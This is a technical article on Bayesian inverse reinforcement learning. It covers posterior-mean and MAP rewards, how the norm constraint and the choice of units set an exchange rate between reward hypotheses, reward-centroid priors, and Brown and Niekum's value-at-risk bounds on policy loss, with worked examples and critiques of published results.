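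Their method divides each pair's loss by the distance between its features, relative to a running average that tracks the drift. Across five training runs, accuracy on a benchmark's reasoning questions rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, and average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.6%. The correction makes the pairs' influence more equal, but it doesn't put the features on a common scale. A feature much larger than the rest also dominates the distance. Placing a unit-norm prior on these features would still require whitening them first, using data gathered after the network has stopped changing.

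## What the posterior mean of unit-norm weights represents

A posterior over reward weights contains many rewards, but an agent can follow only one policy at a time. A common way to choose that policy is to average the sampled weight vectors and plan with the result, which maximizes expected return under the posterior. If every sample is constrained to norm 1, though, the average also depends on that constraint.

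### Planning with the average reward

Suppose an agent has to commit to a policy π before it learns anything more about the reward. Its expected return under the posterior is

E[V(π)] = E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π).

The second step is valid because μ(π) depends on the policy and the environment but not on w. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the optimal policy for a single weight vector, the posterior mean m = E[w]. With 10,000 samples, an engineer has to solve one planning problem instead of 10,000.

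The same policy also minimizes expected policy loss, which is

E[max_π′ w·μ(π′)] − m·μ(π).

The first term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every π.

In the example with policies A and B, the posterior gives probability 0.6 to (1, 0) and 0.4 to (0, 1), so m = (0.6, 0.4). Under m, A is worth 0.60 and B is worth 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, so the agent follows A. The expected losses are 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B, which differ by 0.12, as do the values under m.

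Ramachandran and Amir stated the result as a theorem in 2007. Their policy loss is a vector with one entry for each state the agent might start in, and they measure its size with an Lp norm. According to the theorem, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected size of this vector for every p. They prove that this policy has the highest expected value from each state separately. This is enough to establish the theorem for the L1 norm, which adds up the losses, but not for the other norms.

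To see why, take two equally probable rewards and an agent that makes a separate choice in each of two states. Each pair in the table gives the loss from starting in state 1, then the loss from starting in state 2.

| Policy | Losses under first reward | Losses under second reward | Expected L1 norm | Expected L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the mean reward | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
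| Same, with the other action in state 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1.1) | 1.05 | 0.55 |

The second policy has a higher expected loss in state 2 (0.55 instead of 0.5), but its losses all occur under the same reward, which halves the expected maximum. With a fixed distribution over starting states, the loss is a single number, so the problem does not arise.

### What the length of the mean measures

The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all the same. By the triangle inequality, ‖m‖₂ ≤ E[‖w‖₂] = 1, so the mean m lies inside the L2 ball even though every sample lies on its surface. Only the direction of m matters for planning, but its length ρ = ‖m‖₂, which statisticians call the mean resultant length, measures how well the samples agree.

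If w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior, then

E[w·w′] = E[w]·E[w′] = ρ².

For unit vectors, w·w′ is the cosine of the angle between them, so ρ² is the average cosine between two draws. In the A and B example, two draws are identical with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and perpendicular otherwise, so ρ = √0.52 ≈ 0.72, which is also the L2 length of (0.6, 0.4).

The L1 norm doesn't measure agreement in the same way. The L1 norm of (0.6, 0.4) is 1, although the two rewards have no valued feature in common. When the samples each have an L1 norm of 1, the L1 norm of their mean falls below 1 only if they disagree about the sign of some weight.

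The direction of m is also the best guess at the direction of the true weights, if the measure is expected cosine similarity. For any v with L2 length 1,

E[v·w] = v·m ≤ ‖v‖₂‖m‖₂ = ρ,

with equality when v = m/ρ. In the example, the best guess is (0.83, 0.55), with an expected cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for guessing (1, 0). The argument requires every sample to have L2 length 1. With samples from a ball or from the L1 sphere, longer vectors count for more in the average, so an analyst who wants the best direction should rescale them first.

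The standard model for a posterior with a single peak on the L2 sphere is the von Mises-Fisher distribution. Its density is proportional to exp(κ u·w), where u is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0 is the concentration. At κ = 0 it is uniform. The mean resultant length is

ρ = I_{k/2}(κ) / I_{k/2−1}(κ),

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. With three features, this simplifies to coth κ − 1/κ. A length of 0.72 corresponds to κ of about 2.2 with two features and about 95 with 64 features. In the 64-feature case, a typical sample still lies about 44 degrees from the mean direction.

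Preference data produce approximately this distribution when the choices are very noisy. Let ψ be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one. When βw·ψ is small, the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer is close to ½exp(βw·ψ/2). Multiplying over all answers, with a uniform prior on the sphere, gives a density proportional to

exp((β/2) w·Σψ).

The mean direction is then the direction of Σψ, and κ = β‖Σψ‖₂/2. So with very noisy data, the posterior mean gives positive weight to whatever features the preferred trajectories had more of.

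A single error-free answer rules out half of the sphere and leaves the posterior uniform over the rest. The mean of this posterior has length 0.64 with two features but only 0.10 with 64. The nonnegative-return prior in Bayesian REX also keeps exactly half of the sphere. Before the method uses any preferences, its mean reward therefore has length 0.10 with 64 features and points along the feature totals of the lowest-ranked demonstration.

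A wrong β or sampling error can make ρ misleading. Ghosal and colleagues show that a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards, so an analyst who overestimates β will tend to see more agreement than the evidence supports. Sampling error matters because the average of N independent draws from a uniform distribution has a length of about 1/√N, even though the true mean is zero. With 100 draws, both a length of 0.10 and the direction could be pure noise. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble one another, so 100 of them usually carry less information than 100 independent draws.

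### When opposed rewards cancel

Suppose one feature measures how far a car drives to the right of the road's center, with negative values to the left, and a second measures how smoothly it drives. The data show that the driver cares a great deal about position but don't show which side she prefers. The posterior puts equal probability on the weights (0.99, 0.14) and (−0.99, 0.14), so the mean is (0, 0.14). The mean gives position no weight, although position is by far the more important feature under both hypotheses.

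Policy X keeps far to the right and has feature expectations (10, 1), while policy Y stays in the center and has (0, 0.9). Under the mean reward, X is worth 0.14 and Y is worth 0.126, so the agent picks X because it drives slightly more smoothly. Under the two sampled rewards, X is worth about 10 or about −9.8, while Y is worth 0.126 under both.

The planner has made no error, since X has the higher expected return, but expected return ignores how widely the outcomes vary. The result is also fragile. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first reward to the second makes Y the better choice, and a sampler could easily make an error of that size. The short mean, with ρ = 0.14, is a useful warning. One more comparison between a left-hand and a right-hand trajectory would probably settle the question.

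### Equal norms as an exchange rate

Expected return under the posterior averages returns from different reward functions. This average is meaningful only if those returns are on a common scale. Requiring every weight vector to have norm 1 sets that scale.

Suppose the analyst in the A and B example measures feature 2 in units half the size, which doubles its values. B's feature expectations become (0, 2.4). The analyst again requires unit-norm weights and keeps probabilities of 0.6 on (1, 0) and 0.4 on (0, 1).

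| Units of feature 2 | Expected return of A | Expected return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.48 | A |
| Half the size | 0.60 | 0.96 | B |

The two hypotheses describe the same preferences as before and have the same probabilities, but the agent now follows B. The new vector (0, 1) corresponds to (0, 2) in the old units, so the analyst has doubled the stakes under the second hypothesis without meaning to. (In practice new units would usually change the posterior probabilities as well. Holding them fixed isolates the effect on the average.)

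A change of units is harmless if the analyst converts the weights along with the features. The second vector then becomes (0, 0.5), and B is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 2.4 = 0.48, as before. The decision changes only because the analyst rescales this vector to length 1.

More generally, suppose hypothesis i has probability p_i, direction u_i and length c_i. The mean is

m = Σ p_i c_i u_i.

Probability and length enter the posterior mean only as a product, so doubling the length of a hypothesis's weight vector affects the policy in the same way as doubling its probability relative to the others. In the original units, B overtakes A once the second vector is more than 1.25 times as long as the first. A modest difference in scale that nobody estimated may therefore reverse a decision based on carefully estimated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The choice of norm also matters, since requiring unit L1 norm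 instead of unit L2 norm shrinks rewards spread over many features relative to rewards on one.

Economists face a similar problem when they add up the utilities of different people. Each person's choices reveal how that person ranks the options, but not how one person's gain compares with another's loss. The posterior mean instead combines different hypotheses about the same person's reward weights, at most one of which is correct.

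Fixing β and dropping the norm constraint lets the data influence the exchange rate. A hypothesis under which the choices are decisive then gets a longer weight vector than one under which they are nearly random. This replaces the assumption of equal norms with the assumption that a unit of reward produces the same consistency of choice under every hypothesis. That assumption can also be wrong, because someone may answer easy questions about an unimportant feature very consistently and make many mistakes on hard questions about an important one.

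### The mean and the most probable reward

The main alternative to the mean is the MAP reward, the weight vector with the highest posterior density. In the A and B example it is (1, 0), so the agent follows A whatever the units. The MAP reward avoids the exchange rate by ignoring the size of the stakes, so the agent would still follow A if being wrong under the second hypothesis were a thousand times worse. In general, the MAP reward also depends on a convention, because the location of a density's peak depends on the coordinates. The same posterior can peak at different directions when its density is measured per degree of angle and per unit of length along the L1 diamond.

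Choi and Kim (2011) argued in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the MAP reward is more robust than the mean reward. In their example, the mean reward contradicts the demonstrations. Five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, and with γ = 0.9 the first action is optimal everywhere. The learner is given the optimal action in every state and has to infer only the rewards of the two end states, each constrained to lie between 0 and 1.

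Choi and Kim gave each unknown reward a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, centered on its true value. In the first state, the optimal policy for the posterior mean still chose to return to that state instead of trying to move right. With a uniform prior, it chose the wrong action in two states. The MAP reward produced the correct policy under both priors.

Averaging alone cannot cause such a contradiction. If a policy π is optimal under every reward in the posterior, then w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every w and every alternative π′, so the inequality also holds for the average w. The contradiction must come from rewards under which the demonstrated actions are not optimal, which a softmax likelihood makes less probable but doesn't exclude. Many rewards in this chain are of this kind. If an agent at either end stays put when it cannot move further, the first action is optimal everywhere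 only when the first state's reward is below about 0.26 times the last state's, which is true of only 13% of the possible pairs.

The Gaussian version's setup also favors the MAP reward. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, but cutting the Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The prior's peak stays at the true values, which gives an advantage to a method that searches for the peak. The uniform version doesn't have this flaw.

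The example is compatible with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average over all rewards in the posterior, so another estimate can still do better for a particular true reward. Choi and Kim's grid-world experiments are harder to explain this way, because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian and gave both methods that prior. The table gives the average policy loss over ten sets of demonstrations.

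| Number of features | Loss with mean reward | Loss with MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

If the expert had followed the assumed softmax model and the sampler had found the exact posterior mean, the MAP reward could not have outperformed the mean on average over many draws. But the expert acted optimally, the mean was estimated with a Markov chain, and there were only ten data sets. The MAP weights were also slightly closer to the true weights in L2 distance, although the exact mean minimizes expected squared error. Inaccurate sampling is a plausible explanation, perhaps together with the mismatch between the expert and the softmax model. The MAP reward's practical advantage is that a gradient method can find it without sampling. Choi and Kim report MAP results for 576 and 1,024 features but none for the sampled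 mean.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared the two estimates on Atari games. For each game, they trained one agent on the mean reward from Bayesian REX and another on the MAP reward. The scores are averages over 30 rollouts, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 (2,121.2) | 5,870.3 (1,905.1) |
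| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 (48.8) | 393.1 (63.7) |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 (89.4) | 135.0 (24.8) |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 (41.9) | 606.0 (37.6) |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 (483.1) | 961.3 (392.3) |

The MAP reward's leads in Beam Rider and Breakout are smaller than the sampling error of 30 rollouts. The mean reward's leads in Enduro and Seaquest are far larger than that error, and its lead in Space Invaders is uncertain. These results favor the mean, but reinforcement learning can produce quite different agents from the same reward, and variation between rollouts doesn't measure that difference. T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward network by maximum likelihood, scored 586.8 in Enduro from the same number of demonstrations, more than either version of Bayesian REX, so the poor MAP result there isn't due to a general weakness of single estimates.

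### Averaging every reward that fits

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies the mean-reward identity to choosing a policy for a new environment. An expert demonstrates a policy π_E in one environment, and the agent must act in another, where actions may have different effects and some behavior may be forbidden. Many rewards explain the demonstrations equally well but have different optimal policies in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the lowest average loss over these rewards.

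Their rewards are tables with a separate number for every state and action. This is a linear reward with one feature per state-action pair, so the weight vector is the table itself. They prove that the identity still holds when the new environment has different transition probabilities or a limit on some cost, since neither depends on the unknown reward. (Their printed formula for the mean omits the factor r from the integral, but the proof makes the intended formula clear.)

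Averaging over the fitting rewards requires a bound on their size because the set of fitting rewards is unbounded. An optimal expert stays optimal when the reward is scaled up, and a softmax expert behaves the same when γF(s′) − F(s) is added to the reward, however large F is. Weighting every fitting reward equally would therefore make the integral diverge. Planning for the worst case fails for a similar reason. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, fitting rewards can make the loss of any policy in the new environment arbitrarily large, so the worst-case loss is the same for every policy.

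The usual bound requires every reward to lie between −1 and 1, so the permitted reward tables form a hypercube, the L∞ unit ball. The usual prior is uniform over this hypercube. Lazzati and Metelli object that this prior makes some expert policies more probable than others before any demonstration.

The example has two states and two actions. In state 1, the first action stays and the second moves to state 2. In state 2, both actions stay, but they can give different rewards. With γ close to 1, an optimal expert stays in state 1 only if the reward for staying exceeds both rewards in state 2. These three rewards are independent and uniform, so the expert stays with probability 1/3. Each of the two policies that stay in state 1 has probability 1/6 (a volume of 8/3 out of 16), and each of the two that leave has probability 1/3.

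It is debatable whether this is a defect. State 2 gives the expert two chances at a high reward, which is a good reason to expect an expert to go there. Making all four policies equally probable also expresses a belief about the expert. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the hypercube prior favors no deterministic policy on average when the transition probabilities are uniformly random, so the imbalance comes from the particular environment.

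### Priors that treat policies equally

Lazzati and Metelli replace the hypercube with a set whose shape depends on the environment. For an optimal expert, they write the reward as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γΣ_s′ p(s′|s, a)V(s′) + A(s, a).

Here V(s) is the optimal value from state s, p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and A(s, a) is the advantage, which is 0 for the expert's action and negative for worse actions. Suppose there are S states and n actions, each V(s) lies between −c and c, and each negative advantage is at least −C₂. The possible combinations of V and A then fill a box of volume (2c)^S · C₂^(S(n−1)).

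Converting from V and A to r multiplies this volume by |det(I − γP)|, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. The determinant differs between policies. Lazzati and Metelli compensate by setting c, the limit on V(s), to C₁/|det(I − γP)|^(1/S), which makes the volume (2C₁)^S · C₂^(S(n−1)) for every deterministic policy. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, the determinant is 0.0001 for the policies that stay in state 1, so their limit on V(s) is 100C₁. For the policies that leave, the determinant is 0.01 and the limit is 10C₁.

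They construct similar priors for the softmax model and for the maximum causal entropy model, in which the expert trades off reward against randomness. In both models the probabilities of the expert's actions determine the advantages exactly, so only V remains free.

In Lazzati and Metelli's second example, the prior is even between two policies in the original environment but uneven in the new one, where their formulas give the policies probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 when C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2. The prior over a person's reward also depends on the environment in which that person was observed. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that using different priors for different environments may seem odd, and they present these priors as a mathematical tool rather than a claim about how experts acquire their rewards.

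### A reward for repeating the expert's actions

Under these priors, the range of V is symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and drops out of the mean reward. The advantage averages −C₂/2 for every action the expert rejects and 0 for the action the expert takes. After adding a constant and rescaling, the mean rewards are as follows.

| Model of the expert | Mean reward for action a in state s |
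|---|---|
| Optimal, in a state the expert visits | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for the others |
| Optimal, in a state the expert never visits | 1/n for every action |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π_E(a\|s) |
| Softmax | log π_E(a\|s) − log of the largest action probability in s |

The last two rows assume that the expert visits every state. If a softmax expert takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the mean rewards are 0 and −1.39.

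An engineer can estimate the rewards from recorded demonstrations alone, without sampling. For an optimal expert, the data are sufficient if every state the expert can reach appears at least once. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least 10% of runs, about 60 runs are enough with 95% probability. For the other two models, the number of runs needed also grows as the expert's rarest action becomes rarer, because the reward contains the logarithm of that action's probability.

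The posterior mean loses the information in V about which states are worth reaching. For every fitting reward there is another with the same advantages and the opposite V, so V cancels in the average, as the left-hand and right-hand driving preferences do. The mean therefore rewards only doing what the expert did. This is harmless in the original environment, since Lazzati and Metelli prove that any policy optimal under the mean reward is also optimal under the true one. If an optimal expert has visited every state and there are no constraints, the mean reward makes the expert's policy optimal in every new environment, even one where the actions have different effects. For example, if a car's brake and accelerator were swapped, then wherever the expert braked, the agent would press the same pedal and accelerate.

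A weighted sum of state features generally does not allow this cancellation, because it cannot reward an action independently of where the action leads. The drawback comes from averaging over a very large set of rewards, and a different norm limit on the same tables would not necessarily remove it. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier researchers considered log π_E(a|s) as a reward and found that it can fail in new environments. Those researchers added assumptions to shrink the set of fitting rewards, whereas Lazzati and Metelli address the case where no such assumptions are available.

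Their simulations use a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, four for moving and one for staying put. In the new environment the directions are reversed, so the action that used to move left moves right. In some runs, certain cells are also off limits. The researchers compared the mean-reward policy with one that matches, as closely as possible in L1 distance, how often the expert took each action in each state.

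The two policies were similar, and both tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. The matching policy favored the cells the expert had visited most, while the mean-reward policy treated all visited cells alike. When an obstacle blocked the way, the mean-reward policy went to nearby visited cells at a discount factor of 0.9, but went around the obstacle at 0.99. Planning with an arbitrary fitting reward produced behavior that had little relation to the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli did not score any of these policies under a true reward, so the simulations do not show whether repeating the actions would serve an expert whose goal was to reach a particular cell.

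## Upper bounds on policy loss under unit L1 norm

An engineer can use the posterior mean to choose a policy, but that policy may do badly under another plausible reward. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the staff would want an upper bound on how much worse its policy could perform than the best policy under the demonstrator's reward. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

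In 2017, Brown and Niekum posted a method for computing an upper bound on policy loss, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. The method applies to any policy, including one written by hand.

### What the L1 norm supplies

Rescaling the reward weights rescales every policy loss, so a bound on the loss is meaningful only if the norm of the weights is fixed. Brown and Niekum therefore require ‖w‖₁ = 1. If the features lie between 0 and 1, two policies' discounted totals for any one feature differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The loss is a weighted sum of these differences, so when the weights have an L1 norm of 1, it can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) either. With γ = 0.9, as in most of their experiments, the loss is at most 10.

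Under the constraint, a policy can still have different losses for different rewards. As in the block world, adding the same number to every weight and then rescaling can shrink every loss without changing the optimal policies. Brown and Niekum acknowledge that infinitely many rewards, with different losses, can explain the same behavior. To deal with this, they consider taking either the worst reward on the L1 sphere or a high quantile of the loss under the posterior.

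### The worst-case feature-count bound

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and has feature expectations μ_E. The loss of a policy π is then

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖∞ = ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖∞.

The right-hand side is the L∞ norm, the dual of the L1 norm, and equals the largest mismatch in any one feature. Brown and Niekum call this the worst-case feature-count bound. It is never larger than the L2 distance that Abbeel and Ng used.

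In practice μ_E is unknown, so the analyst estimates it by averaging the feature totals in the demonstrations. This estimate can be far off when there are few demonstrations, and it requires complete trajectories. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the formula limits only how far the robot falls short of the demonstrator, so a robot that copied a poor demonstrator exactly would get a bound of 0.

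The bound also does not account for how plausible each reward is, because the maximization ranges over the whole L1 sphere, including rewards under which the demonstrator's behavior would make no sense.

### From sampled rewards to a bound

The second approach uses the posterior. Let Z be the loss of policy π under a reward drawn from the posterior. The α-value-at-risk of Z is the smallest z such that Z ≤ z with posterior probability at least α. Brown and Niekum estimate it as follows.

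1. Run the Markov chain on the L1 sphere described earlier and keep N weight vectors w₁, …, w_N.
2. For each one, compute the loss Z_i = max_π′ w_i·μ(π′) − w_i·μ(π).
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and call them Y₁, …, Y_N.
4. Return Y_k, where k = ⌈Nα + q√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2⌉ and q is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

Step 2 takes less computation than it seems to. Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the chain has already found the optimal value for each sampled reward in order to compute the likelihood. We need to compute the feature expectations of π only once, and each loss then takes one dot product and one subtraction.

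This loss compares π with the best policy for each sampled reward, not with the demonstrator. The method can therefore use suboptimal demonstrations, and even isolated state-action pairs. It also covers starting states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

The index k in step 4 is deliberately higher than Nα. An analyst who simply took the loss at position Nα would underestimate the true quantile about half the time. To see how much higher to go, note that each independent sample falls below the true quantile with probability α (ignoring ties), so the number that do is binomial. Y_j is at least as large as the quantile whenever no more than j − 1 samples fall below it, which has probability

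Σ C(N, i) αⁱ(1 − α)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to j − 1.

The formula for k approximates this sum with a normal distribution. Brown and Niekum's settings for the Markov chain leave 495 samples.

| Quantile α | Position of the plain estimate | Position of the 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 446 | 456 |
| 0.95 | 471 | 478 |
| 0.99 | 491 | 494 |

For α = 0.99, the bound is the second-largest loss in the sample, so it depends heavily on a few extreme draws. With fewer than 299 independent samples, even the largest loss would not be a 95% confidence limit on this quantile.

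The normal approximation slightly overstates the confidence at α = 0.95. The exact sum gives a confidence of 93.8% for the 478th loss, and the 479th is the first to reach 95%. Brown uses the exact distribution in his dissertation. The inverse binomial function in his algorithm returns 478, but this is the number of samples allowed below the quantile, so the bound should be the 479th loss.

A bigger problem is that successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) note that the calculation assumes independent samples and say they skip draws to reduce the correlation. Any remaining correlation usually makes the true confidence lower than stated.

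### The two probabilities

A "95% confidence bound on the 0.95-value-at-risk" contains two probabilities. The value-at-risk level, α = 0.95, is the share of the posterior over rewards under which the loss must stay within the bound, so a higher α means more caution about unlikely rewards. The confidence level, 1 − δ = 0.95, accounts for sampling error. It is the chance that the bound computed from a finite set of draws is at least as large as the true quantile.

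Drawing more samples reduces only the second kind of uncertainty, sampling error. With 495 samples, the 0.95 limit is at position 478, which is the 0.966 quantile of the sample. With 49,500 samples, it would be at the 0.952 quantile. The margin for sampling error would almost disappear, but the posterior would be as wide as before. Narrowing the posterior requires more demonstrations or stronger assumptions.

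*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy probably approximately correct if the posterior probability of a loss of ε or more is at most δ. This δ corresponds to Brown and Niekum's 1 − α, not to their δ.

Both probabilities assume that the prior and β are correct. They also assume the chosen norm, because it defines the units of the loss.

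### Tests in random grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain features, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and sideways otherwise. For each grid, they drew true weights from the L1 sphere, computed the optimal policy and recorded 100-step trajectories from up to nine starting cells. They evaluated the policy that was optimal for the MAP reward. They set the inverse temperature (their c) to 100 because the demonstrations contained no mistakes.

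Accuracy is the share of grids in which the bound was at least as large as the true loss, and bound error is the bound minus the true loss. Both measures are needed because a bound of 10 would be accurate in every grid but too loose to be useful. The worst-case bound was accurate in every grid. The value-at-risk bounds were also highly accurate and much tighter, and they settled after a few demonstrations.

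They then evaluated policies made by switching the optimal policy to a suboptimal action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the worst-case bound's error was four times that of the loosest value-at-risk bound, but only the 0.99 bound kept its accuracy as the number of switched cells grew. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for policies that were wrong in more than three quarters of the cells.

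### Comparison with Syed and Schapire's bound

A further experiment evaluated the policy found by Abbeel and Ng's projection method. Here Brown and Niekum compared their bounds with one based on Syed and Schapire's theorem on how many demonstrations are enough. Solving that theorem for ε gives a bound for a fixed number of demonstrations m:

ε = (3/(1 − γ)) · √((2/m) · ln(2k/δ)), where k is the number of features.

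| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.99-value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| From the theorem | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

(The text describes the value-at-risk figures as average bound errors, in which case the bounds themselves were slightly higher.)

The figures in the last row come from Brown and Niekum's table, but they do not match the formula at the paper's stated settings of k = 8, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. For one demonstration, the formula gives about 102 at those settings. The printed 142.59 results from γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, so Brown and Niekum may have entered the confidence level in place of δ. They also report that matching their 0.94 with the theorem would take 23,146 demonstrations, but the stated settings give about 11,800. Brown's dissertation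 repeats the original figures.

The error hardly affects the comparison, because 102 and 142.59 are both far above 10, the largest loss possible in these grids. At the stated settings, the theorem's bound falls below 10 only after 104 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum describe their bounds as two to three orders of magnitude tighter. Compared with the limit of 10, which holds without any demonstrations, their bound of 0.94 from a single demonstration is about 11 times tighter, which is still a large improvement.

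The theorem's bound assumes nothing about which weights in the permitted set are likely, and it holds however the expert chooses actions. The value-at-risk bound is much smaller because it assumes a uniform prior and a softmax model of the demonstrator. If either assumption is badly wrong, the bound can be too low.

### Mistakes in the demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested the softmax model on noisy demonstrations, in which the demonstrator took an optimal action with probability 0.8 at each step and a random one otherwise. For 1 < c ≤ 10, the 0.95 bounds remained highly accurate and were tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, they were tighter still but often fell below the true loss.

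Overestimating the inverse temperature c makes small mistakes in the demonstrations too improbable under the true reward. An action whose Q-value is 0.1 below the best is about 2.7 times less likely than the best action at c = 10, but 148 times less likely at c = 50. After a few such mistakes, the posterior concentrates on rewards under which those actions are nearly optimal, and the sampled losses are similar to one another but wrong.

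An engineer could not see this from the bound, which looks better as c rises. Brown and Niekum could check it only because they knew the true rewards. They leave tuning c to future work, and Brown adds that without correct tuning, the method degrades as demonstrations get worse.

The range of c that worked is also specific to the L1 norm. For a reward that weights all eight features equally, c = 50 under L2 would be equivalent to c = 141 under L1.

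### Ranking three drivers

The driving experiment has a three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. The reward uses six features, one for each of the three lanes and two off-road strips, and one for being in collision. Brown and Niekum recorded a single 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. They used it to rank three policies. One avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, another stays on the road but ignores other cars, and the third stays on the road and tries to hit them. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

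| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95-value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one who seeks collisions. It puts all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, which for the safe driver is presumably the right lane, since it spends far more time there than the demonstrator did. The worst reward would then be −1 for being in the right lane and 0 for everything else, including collisions. This reward is inconsistent with the demonstration, in which the demonstrator used the right lane freely and tried to avoid other cars. The value-at-risk bound gives such rewards little probability and ranks the drivers correctly.

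This example illustrates the worst-case bound's weakness well, but it is only a modest test of the alternative, because the three policies differ greatly in how many cars they hit and the "true" ranking comes from the designers' judgment rather than a known reward.

### Choosing policies and questions with the bound

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, one demonstration suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. The maximum-likelihood reward makes red only slightly worse, so its optimal policy crosses red cells. Starting from this policy, their algorithm tries changing the action in each cell, keeps the single change that lowers the 0.99-value-at-risk most, and repeats until no change lowers it further. The resulting policy avoids the red cells.

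In their symposium paper, they used the bound to decide when a robot has received enough demonstrations. The example is a grid with a goal worth 0.5 and red cells worth −0.5. After two demonstrations, all the value-at-risk bounds were below 0.0074. The worst-case bound needed a third demonstration from a new starting cell, although that demonstration added no information about the reward.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) has the robot compute the value-at-risk separately for each starting state and ask what to do in the state where it is highest. In one grid world where a run could start in any state, asking about random states took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

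Stopping rules like these need a loss threshold, but a threshold of 0.01 means little without knowing how much a loss of 0.01 matters on the L1 scale. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) call thresholds in raw reward units uninterpretable and use a normalized loss instead.

### What the accuracy figures test

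In the grid experiments, the true weights were drawn from the method's prior, the uniform distribution on the L1 sphere, so high accuracy was close to guaranteed. If the weights come from the prior and the demonstrator follows the assumed softmax model, then, given the demonstrations, the true weights are another draw from the posterior. The true loss is therefore at or below the posterior's α-quantile with probability at least α, whatever the prior is.

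An accuracy of 0.98 for the 0.95 bound is therefore good evidence that the sampler and the code work. It also shows that optimal demonstrations do little harm to a method that assumes softmax ones. It is not evidence that people's rewards resemble uniform draws from the L1 sphere. The noise experiment violated the assumption about the demonstrator, and accuracy fell at c = 50. Brown and Niekum did not run a similar experiment that violated the assumption about the prior.

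Such an experiment could well have produced poor results. Under the uniform prior with eight features, the probability that one feature has more than 90% of the total weight is 8 × 0.1⁷, or 1 in 1.25 million. The 200 grids almost certainly included no reward like this, but someone who cares mainly about avoiding one kind of terrain would have such a reward.

Suppose the demonstrations show that this person dislikes the terrain but not how much. The distribution of the weight's size then comes from the prior, and its 0.95-quantile is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 0.35. If the policy's loss comes entirely from crossing that terrain and the true weight is −0.9, the true loss is about 2.6 times the bound. Demonstrations in which the person visibly gives up something else to avoid the terrain would reveal more about the weight's size.

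In the symposium paper, Brown and Niekum call the best choice of prior an open question. They note that the softmax likelihood tends to favor rewards that guide the agent at every step, and suggest that a different likelihood might work better when the true reward is sparse. All the test rewards were exact weighted sums of the eight features, in the same units the method used.

### How the norm and the units change the result

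With eight features, rescaling each sampled reward to L2 norm 1 while keeping the same posterior over directions would multiply each loss by a factor between 1 and √8, depending on how evenly the weights are spread. The bound after one demonstration would change from 0.94 to somewhere between 0.94 and 2.65, even though the robot, the demonstrator and the evidence stayed the same.

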